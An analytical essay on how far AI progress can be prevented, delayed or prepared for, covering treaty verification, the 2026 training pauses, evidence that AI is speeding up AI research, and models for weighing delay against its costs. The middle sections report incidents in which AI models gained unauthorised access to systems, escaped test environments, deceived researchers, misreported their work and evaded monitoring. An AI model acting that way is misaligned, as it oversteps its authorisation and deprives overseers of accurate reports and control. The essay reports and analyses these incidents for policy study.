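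The first row could change. Grace argues that AI that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is worthless to them, so they have no strong economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they thought the danger was small. How much developers and governments would give up by holding back therefore depends partly on what they believe about the risk, and evidence can change those beliefs.

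### Could inspectors check a treaty?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI treaty would need a better way to verify compliance.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement that focuses on verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and would monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used.

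We can estimate how much someone could do in secret with a cluster at that limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would need:

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

That is about five years. Anyone who wanted to finish a forbidden run sooner would need hundreds of chips, which use a lot of power and come from a supply chain with few manufacturers. With today's methods, inspectors would have a good chance of finding such a run, provided they could also account for the chips already sold.

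Better methods would weaken the limit. If efficiency improved by 6× a year, the low end of the planning range for algorithmic progress, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of 2 × 10²⁶ does today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the draft's weakest part, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but a new training method may be a page of mathematics on a laptop. Interviews and whistleblower rewards would help, but a government determined to cheat might keep a small team's work secret for years.

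The draft treaty is good at detecting large training runs but bad at detecting research. MIRI admits that new methods could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Such a treaty would probably delay advanced AI, and the length of the delay would depend on how far secret research could get without large experiments.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the two best-known AI companies stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then saw signs that Astra, a model in development, might cross the "critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. Roughly, a model crosses that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model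 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking ability before.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. The company also held back its largest planned run of this kind. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

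On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an error in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both.

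Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which covered only the higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Most training had resumed by the start of September, but some environments were still closed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month.

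On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which fits an 11-day pause only if OpenAI waited more than two weeks to start it. During the pause, OpenAI still released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

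OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and which it expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

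### What followed in October and November

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier, now without internet access. During the pause, it had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown ways to do so, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not yet verified the repairs. Verification would be harder for inspectors from a rival country than for friendly outsiders who have the company's cooperation.

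On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. Honest reporting, one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, was therefore still a problem in the model that replaced it. Because the comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

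### How much delay, and of what

Because GPT-6.1 did not come out on schedule, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release it. The two training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so OpenAI could pause for 25 days without losing its lead over them.

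The new safeguards may delay development as much as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the whole cost of developing a model rose by that much, and efficiency improved by 6× a year, the delay under the formula for rising costs would be ln(1.2)/ln(6) years, or about five weeks. That is an upper estimate, because monitoring applies to only part of a developer's work.

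The pauses are evidence that competition leaves a leading company some room to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused even though they are fierce rivals and, as Axios reported, Anthropic had in February withdrawn a promise to pause dangerous training. But we learn little about how one company responds when another holds back, because their summer pauses probably overlapped and each was reacting to its own incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that neither company was guaranteed to take enough time, and that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

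A close precedent is the moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), which Grace also lists. Leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and then resumed work under those rules. The moratorium lasted less than a year and helped the field continue. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

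OpenAI and Anthropic likewise paused so that they could continue more safely, and neither meant to give up the systems it was training. They also had business reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. None of these pauses came close to testing whether a technology can be prevented. That would require a developer or government to hold back a system that worked as intended and that customers wanted, and to do so for longer than its lead over its rivals.

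## Which AI developments could still be prevented, delayed or redirected

The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they do not show how far a determined company or government could hold AI back. That depends on the development as well as the actor. For each of seven developments, the table gives an event that people could check by a stated date. The first percentage is the chance of the event if nobody restrains AI. The next three show how low each of three actors could push that chance by using all its powers: a single frontier developer that stops work, the US government, and the American and Chinese governments together. The threshold for near-inevitability is again 90%.

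All the percentages are judgements rather than results from a model or survey. A reasonable person could put most of those in the last four rows 20 points higher or lower.

| Development and event | No restraint | One developer | US government | US and China | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains: by the end of 2028, a model scores at least 10 points above the best of November 2026 on Epoch's Capabilities Index | 98% | 97% | 75% | 35% | Rivals replace any one company, but two governments could shut down nearly all large training runs | Fairly high |
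| Wide access: by the end of 2028, anyone can download a model as capable as the best one on sale in September 2026 | 97% | 96% | 90% | 40% | Chinese companies release strong models, and their government could stop them | Fairly high |
| Cyber and military use: during 2028, a government uses AI agents to attack another country's computers | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | Good enough models are already in many hands | High |
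| AI research: by the end of 2028, outside evaluators find that AI leads over half of the research at a frontier developer | 80% | 77% | 45% | 15% | The trend is steep, but developers choose how much to hand over | Low |
| Labour: by the end of 2040, Americans do less than half as much paid work per adult as in 2025 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% | Law, ownership and demand affect which jobs people keep | Low |
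| AGI: by the end of 2035, one system matches typical professionals in nine in ten desk-based occupations | 75% | 74% | 60% | 25% | Progress is fast, but unknown obstacles may remain | Low |
| Superintelligence: by the end of 2035, AI outperforms the best human teams in nearly every intellectual field | 55% | 54% | 42% | 12% | Nobody knows how far research by AI can speed itself up | Very low |

On these figures, three of the events are near-inevitable for a single developer, two for the US government, and one for the two governments together. Most of the figures would be higher for a later date, because a ban on large training runs gets easier to evade each year as methods improve.

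Acting alone, the US government would probably fail to prevent the first event, even if it closed every large training run in the country. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were among the best public models on Epoch's index, and Zvi described them as level in *AI #195*. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, which trail the closed leaders by about 8 points. To bring about the first event, their models would need to gain 18 points in two years, which is less than two-thirds of the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. But the developers would have fewer American models to learn from, and the United States could tighten its chip controls.

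Governments can't prevent AI cyberattacks by limiting future models, because existing ones are good enough to carry them out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. How militaries use AI is much less settled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspector checks that they comply, but both countries give up little by keeping the promise.

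### What a steady trend already contains

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A few months later, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

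If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every seven months, the average rate between 2019 and 2025, it would reach about 170 hours after two years, or a month of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of work. The tasks come from software engineering, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers in general.

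Other measures also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted results held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, which it attributes to models trained to reason at length.

A straight line on such a graph depends partly on people's decisions. In the years it covers, developers bought more compute every year, and no major government limited how much they could use for training. Better methods accounted for only 54% of the frontier's yearly rise on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the rise would have been nearly halved if developers had stopped adding compute, even if methods had kept improving as quickly.

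Methods would probably have improved more slowly too, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and conclude that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. They then apply OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly than before. In one case, AI models reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the past trend continued.

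*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, notes that time horizons, effective training compute and the revenue of AI companies have all been growing about tenfold a year. Its author leans towards seeing the similar growth rates as a coincidence. If the three are linked, however, progress would slow once customers stopped increasing their spending. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for two years, because investors have already paid for many of the data centres. But that forecast assumes people will carry on as they have been, so it doesn't show that the trend is near-inevitable, which would mean it continued even if they acted differently.

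### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The trend could also become steeper without extra spending if AI does more of the research. On 5 November, METR published a report on whether this is happening at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff.

Zvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR, taking account of evidence it couldn't publish, estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

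METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, not of total progress, according to economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. If the old speed was 1 and the new speed is 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would still be moving at 1.18 without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. But compute was still growing, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could keep up the pace without buying more.

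Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain isn't the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to judge the risk from automated research. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share a of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by:

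1 / ((1 − a) + a/12)

This equals 2 when a is about 55%. The work that AI can't speed up soon takes most of the time.

Outsiders can't check the report, which is its main weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

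The published scores are also consistent with a less dramatic explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability, and that the speed-up is only 1.4 times after accounting for that jump. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but readers who haven't seen the other reasons have to take METR's word for them. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, so the company could have been partly catching up.

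In September, before METR's report, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post for Noahpinion that no runaway acceleration was near. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He wrote that each further gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last and require exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. METR's report is evidence that it has accelerated at Anthropic, but OpenAI published data later in November that support Naam. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, and judges OpenAI's data to be richer than METR's.

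The underlying disagreement is about whether AI speeds up research by more than each further step adds to the work. Suppose each step of progress makes research r times faster, while the next step of the same size takes h times as much work. Each step then takes h/r times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, r is 2 and h is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months, and the total stays below 48 months however many steps follow. This is the "intelligence explosion" that many safety researchers fear. If h is 2.4 instead, the next two steps take 14.4 months and 17.3 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps with every step.

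The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think h is probably large, because each unit of progress in AI has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects r to be large. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that one automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human. But fifty times as many ideas would not help much without more chips to test them on. METR looked for such bottlenecks and found none likely to stop progress within a year, though it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident.

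The published evidence therefore suggests that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress on tasks that are easy to grade, but it doesn't show that this is happening across the industry or that the feedback will lead to runaway acceleration. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research early in the year to leading about a quarter by August, under human supervision. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, has that research nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. Todd was more doubtful earlier in 2026, when he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

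Developers still decide how much research to hand over to AI. Anthropic said in its latest stock market filing that AI had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold the company had set for itself. Its policy calls for better security and closer monitoring at that point. Anthropic could also have required a person to choose every experiment. A government could require this of every company it regulates, but evaluators would need to be inside the companies to enforce the rule.

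Smith thinks slowing AI progress would achieve little. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he says, halving the speed of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He may be right about the halt. But in his 2032 example, halving the speed would mean no explosion by the end of 2033, so governments could still affect whether one happens by that date. The value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra years.

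### Does competition have to automate every job?

Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. They expect this in virtually every job because machines could, in principle, perform any task. Full automation could have a large advantage because it removes the limit that human labor places on output. If a person has to do a tenth of every job, even perfect tools let a worker finish at most ten times as many jobs.

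This is a good argument that somebody will try to build and sell such systems. To conclude that most human work will end, Barnett and colleagues also have to assume that the law lets the cheapest producer outcompete the others, that owners want to replace their staff, and that customers don't mind.

The law often limits automation. American airliners fly themselves for most of a journey, but regulations still require two pilots. A legislature could also require a human judge, a human teacher or a doctor who signs each prescription. Ownership matters because owners decide what to do with the savings from automation. A hospital owned by its doctors has less reason to replace them than one owned by outside investors, and voters who own shares in AI companies through a public fund may welcome automation that they would otherwise resist. Customers can also keep human roles alive, as in chess,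 where people still pay to watch the human champions even though computers have played better than any human for about twenty years.

A country could probably keep a large part of its workforce in jobs protected from automation, because many people work in services that foreigners can't easily supply from abroad. A country that insisted on human nurses would pay more for nursing but wouldn't lose its patients to a rival. Barnett and colleagues could answer that such protections make a country poor. They have a point about armies and exported goods, since a country that bans automated factories will lose sales to one that doesn't. Even in services, the lost growth might become very large if full automation worked as well as Barnett and colleagues hope.

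Jedlička makes a related criticism of scenarios in which AI gradually pushes people out of the economy and government. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, new parties and changes in what people find acceptable. In 2024, dockworkers on the American east coast went on strike partly over automation and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Opposition doesn't always win, though. Smith cites research on electrification and computerised machines which found that a technology raises productivity in an industry very quickly once it becomes useful enough there. Workers may have little time to organise if AI reaches that point in many industries at once.

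Governments have more control over whether AI replaces human workers than over most of the other developments, because each government makes the law for its own labour market. The US government could keep most Americans in paid work even if it couldn't stop anyone from building machines that can do their jobs.

### Could AGI be out of reach?

Nothing infeasible is inevitable, and a few researchers think human-level AI is infeasible, at least by present methods. The most ambitious argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any machine-learning method she likes. She has to find a program A, no larger than some fixed size, that responds to a new situation s as a human might. They ask only that it do slightly better than chance:

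P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the subset that would be humanlike in situation s, and ε is a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast general method for finding such programs would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. As situations become more complex, the time the engineer needs grows too fast for any practical computer to handle. They conclude that building human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, and that the systems that companies sell are at best decoys.

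Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns with no useful regularities. An engineer needs only a method that works for human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Problems that are hard in general often have solvable cases. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, but by 2006 mathematicians had found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 points.

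Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. Language models already give humanlike replies far more often than chance would produce them, so human behaviour, at least in conversation, can't be one of the hard cases. Conversation is only a small part of what people do, but defenders of the theorem who rely on that would need a proof about the rest.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, has a narrower doubt. He thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In talks from 2023 he argued that a model which writes one token at a time will drift away from a correct answer. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

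(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Models trained to reason at length often do notice an error and go back to correct it, which helps explain how they now finish tasks that take an expert many hours.

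LeCun's other objection, that an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves and that text alone can't supply one, has held up better. Robots are still much less capable than programs that write code or prove theorems. He still thinks human-level AI is possible, however, and has proposed a different design for reaching it. If he is right, AGI will probably come later and in another form, and companies will have spent a lot of money on the wrong approach.

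These doubts are one reason to give AGI by 2035 a 75% chance, rather than 95%, if nobody restrains AI development. Another is that there may be obstacles nobody has thought of yet.

### Forecasts and what they take for granted

Many people who study AI risk brought their forecasts forward after METR's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had predicted much less acceleration for 2026 and said the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Mother Jones notes that these people belong to a small, close-knit community, and that even there most expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

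Surveys of the wider field have given later dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For a similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents had no firm view on either question. The date for all tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

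AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The respondents' dates therefore apply only to a world with no war, collapse or effective ban, and we can't use them to argue that a ban would fail. Some more recent forecasts are similarly conditional. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of an AI in 2027 that could fully automate AI research at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if "we do nothing to slow down", and says that timelines would lengthen if developers or governments limited progress.

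Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, thinks there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He also wants developers to pause, which suggests he thinks the outcome can still be changed. Other forecasters often give a date without mentioning restraint. A government should ask them for two forecasts, one assuming the policies they expect and one assuming the strictest policy it could carry out.

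### What could stay open after AGI arrives

If a company built AGI in 2032, people would still have to decide who controls it, how closely outsiders can inspect it and how much it may do without human approval.

Control could lie with the company, with its government or with anyone who downloads the weights, and choices made well before 2032 would affect which outcome came about. If the company had poor security, a foreign intelligence service might get the weights within weeks, and nobody could take them back. If a government had already merged the leading developers into one project, a handful of officials might control the most powerful technology in the world. The public could have more influence if a legislature had decided beforehand who may give the system orders and who may refuse them.

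Inspection depends on law and engineering. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as employees have. It has compared such evaluators to bank examiners, who enter by legal right, but METR's access depends on the company's permission. A law could give evaluators access to everything and let them decide what to publish. Developers can also make inspection easier by building models whose reasoning people can read and by publishing regular measurements. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has released figures showing how well its successive base models predict text and has suggested that others could use this measure to track the pace of progress. Inspection is harder if developers train a model without a readable chain of reasoning, because nobody knows how to recover one afterwards.

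How much autonomy to give AI may be the hardest of these choices to keep open. An AGI could only answer questions, act only with approval, or run a company by itself. Zvi describes many people rejecting "handoverism", letting AI take over decisions about the future, but warns that strong pressures will push towards it anyway. One such pressure is the time that reviews take. Suppose an AI agent needs approval after each hour of work and the reviewer takes 10 minutes. Reviews then take up 14% of the schedule. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it finishes the same work in 6 minutes, but the reviewer still takes 10, so reviews take up over 60%. A company that skipped them would finish more than twice as fast.

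Governments could reduce this pressure by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model's weights or firing a weapon. Reviewers would then have far fewer decisions to make, and companies would gain less by removing the reviewers.

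## How to divide effort between prevention, delay and preparation

Governments, companies and charities have limited money and influence for dealing with the dangers of AI. They can try to prevent a harmful development, delay it, or prepare for it so that it does less damage. How they should divide their effort depends partly on how likely the development is to happen whatever they do.

Let q be the probability that the development is unavoidable for whoever is deciding. If it is avoidable, suppose that it will still happen unless somebody makes an extra effort to stop it, and that this effort works with probability s. The same effort spent on preparation would remove a share r of the harm. Prevention is then the better choice when:

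(1 − q)s > r

If s is 5% and r is 2%, prevention and preparation are equally good when q is 60%. A funder should try to prevent the development if q is lower and prepare for it if q is higher.

Suppose q is 30% but the funder treats the development as certain. She spends everything on preparation and removes 2% of the expected harm, when prevention would have removed 3.5%. If q is 90% and she ignores the 10% chance that the development is avoidable, she loses nothing, because preparation still removes 2% and prevention would have removed only 0.5%.

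In practice, spending usually has diminishing returns, so it is worth putting some of the budget into each of prevention, delay and preparation. The table assumes that benefits grow with the square root of spending, so a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole.

| Chance that the development is unavoidable | All on prevention | All on preparation | Half on each | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
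| 10% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

*Share of the expected harm removed*

If q is 30%, a funder does best by putting three-quarters of her money into prevention, and she achieves only half of what she could if she treats the development as certain. If q is 90%, the best share for prevention is about 6%, and leaving it out lowers her result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A funder with little idea of q can split her money evenly and never do more than 30% worse than the best split.

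The right division of effort also depends on who is deciding. One company has almost no chance of preventing wide access to powerful models, but the American and Chinese governments might be able to if they acted together. The company should therefore mostly prepare, while the governments have good reason to consider prevention.

The model leaves out a lot. Prevention may not have diminishing returns, because a partial treaty can be worthless. The value of r also varies enormously between dangers. Banks can prepare for a wave of AI fraud, but it is hard to see how anyone could prepare for an AI that takes control of the world. If r is only 0.1%, prevention is better until q reaches 98%.

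Prevention can also have downsides beyond the effort spent on it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. A ban on an AI capability would also take away its benefits, and that loss should count in deciding whether to ban it.

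### What a few extra years are worth

The formula leaves out the value of delay, because it treats a development as either happening or not. Noah Smith expects slower progress to put off an intelligence explosion by only two to five years, and he jokes in Noahpinion that people could use the time to see their loved ones and try new restaurants. He would probably say that the omission hardly matters.

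Smith accepts that slower progress could help safety researchers catch up if AI kept improving steadily. But he thinks that in an intelligence explosion their work would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would decide its own values.

Grace describes a habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as if it lasted no time at all. She thinks a delay of a year or two could be very valuable. One year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction has to go to something useful for the delay to matter. Relations between governments may also improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020, so people who secure one year of delay might be able to secure more.

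Suppose an intelligence explosion today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work lowers that chance by two percentage points. Smith's five-year delay would halve the risk to 10%, and his two-year delay would lower it to 16%. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction would save 800 million lives on average. If safety work lowered the risk by only 0.2 points a year, a five-year delay would reduce the risk to 19%.

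So the disagreement is mainly about whether methods developed on weaker systems would still work on much stronger ones. They might, if the AI systems doing research at the start of the explosion were honest and reported problems to people. But OpenAI has had trouble getting even its current models to report accurately on their own work, so it isn't safe to assume the risk will fall by two points a year.

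In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan builds a model around this uncertainty. It covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts in nearly everything. The model assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates.

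In the model, danger builds up with every month that a risky system is in use and with each step to a stronger system. Slower progress means more months of exposure. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting research compute so that the period lasts 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The results are very different if safety research works as well as Gan's main scenario assumes. The developer could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2% by spending a year using all its compute for safety, then developing AI at the original pace while putting its spare compute into more safety work. If safety research were about 30% less productive, the chance would be 8%. The value of delay therefore depends almost entirely on how well people use the time.

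### The cost of waiting

Delay has costs even if safety research goes well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes the basic trade-off, in which waiting exposes people to other dangers for longer but gives them time to make the transition safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for heart disease, which will kill her if she waits too long.

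His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. But hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom addresses this in a later version by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, which makes the best launch dates somewhat later.

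In his more realistic models, the launch can be delayed while safety improves, and the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon disappears, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little.

We can apply Bostrom's assumptions to the 20% risk that falls by two points a year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one in forty. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year, so the gain from waiting almost equals the loss from deaths, and the best delay is only about a year and a half.

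But a one-in-forty death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, and his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged. At the real rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait for the risk to disappear. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, launching immediately would kill 1.6 billion on average, so in this example a long delay is better even for people alive today.

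The best launch date differs between people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy teenager. Future generations would gain from a safer launch even if it came much later, but Bostrom leaves them out of this paper. He notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the new paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent.

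### Stored-up compute

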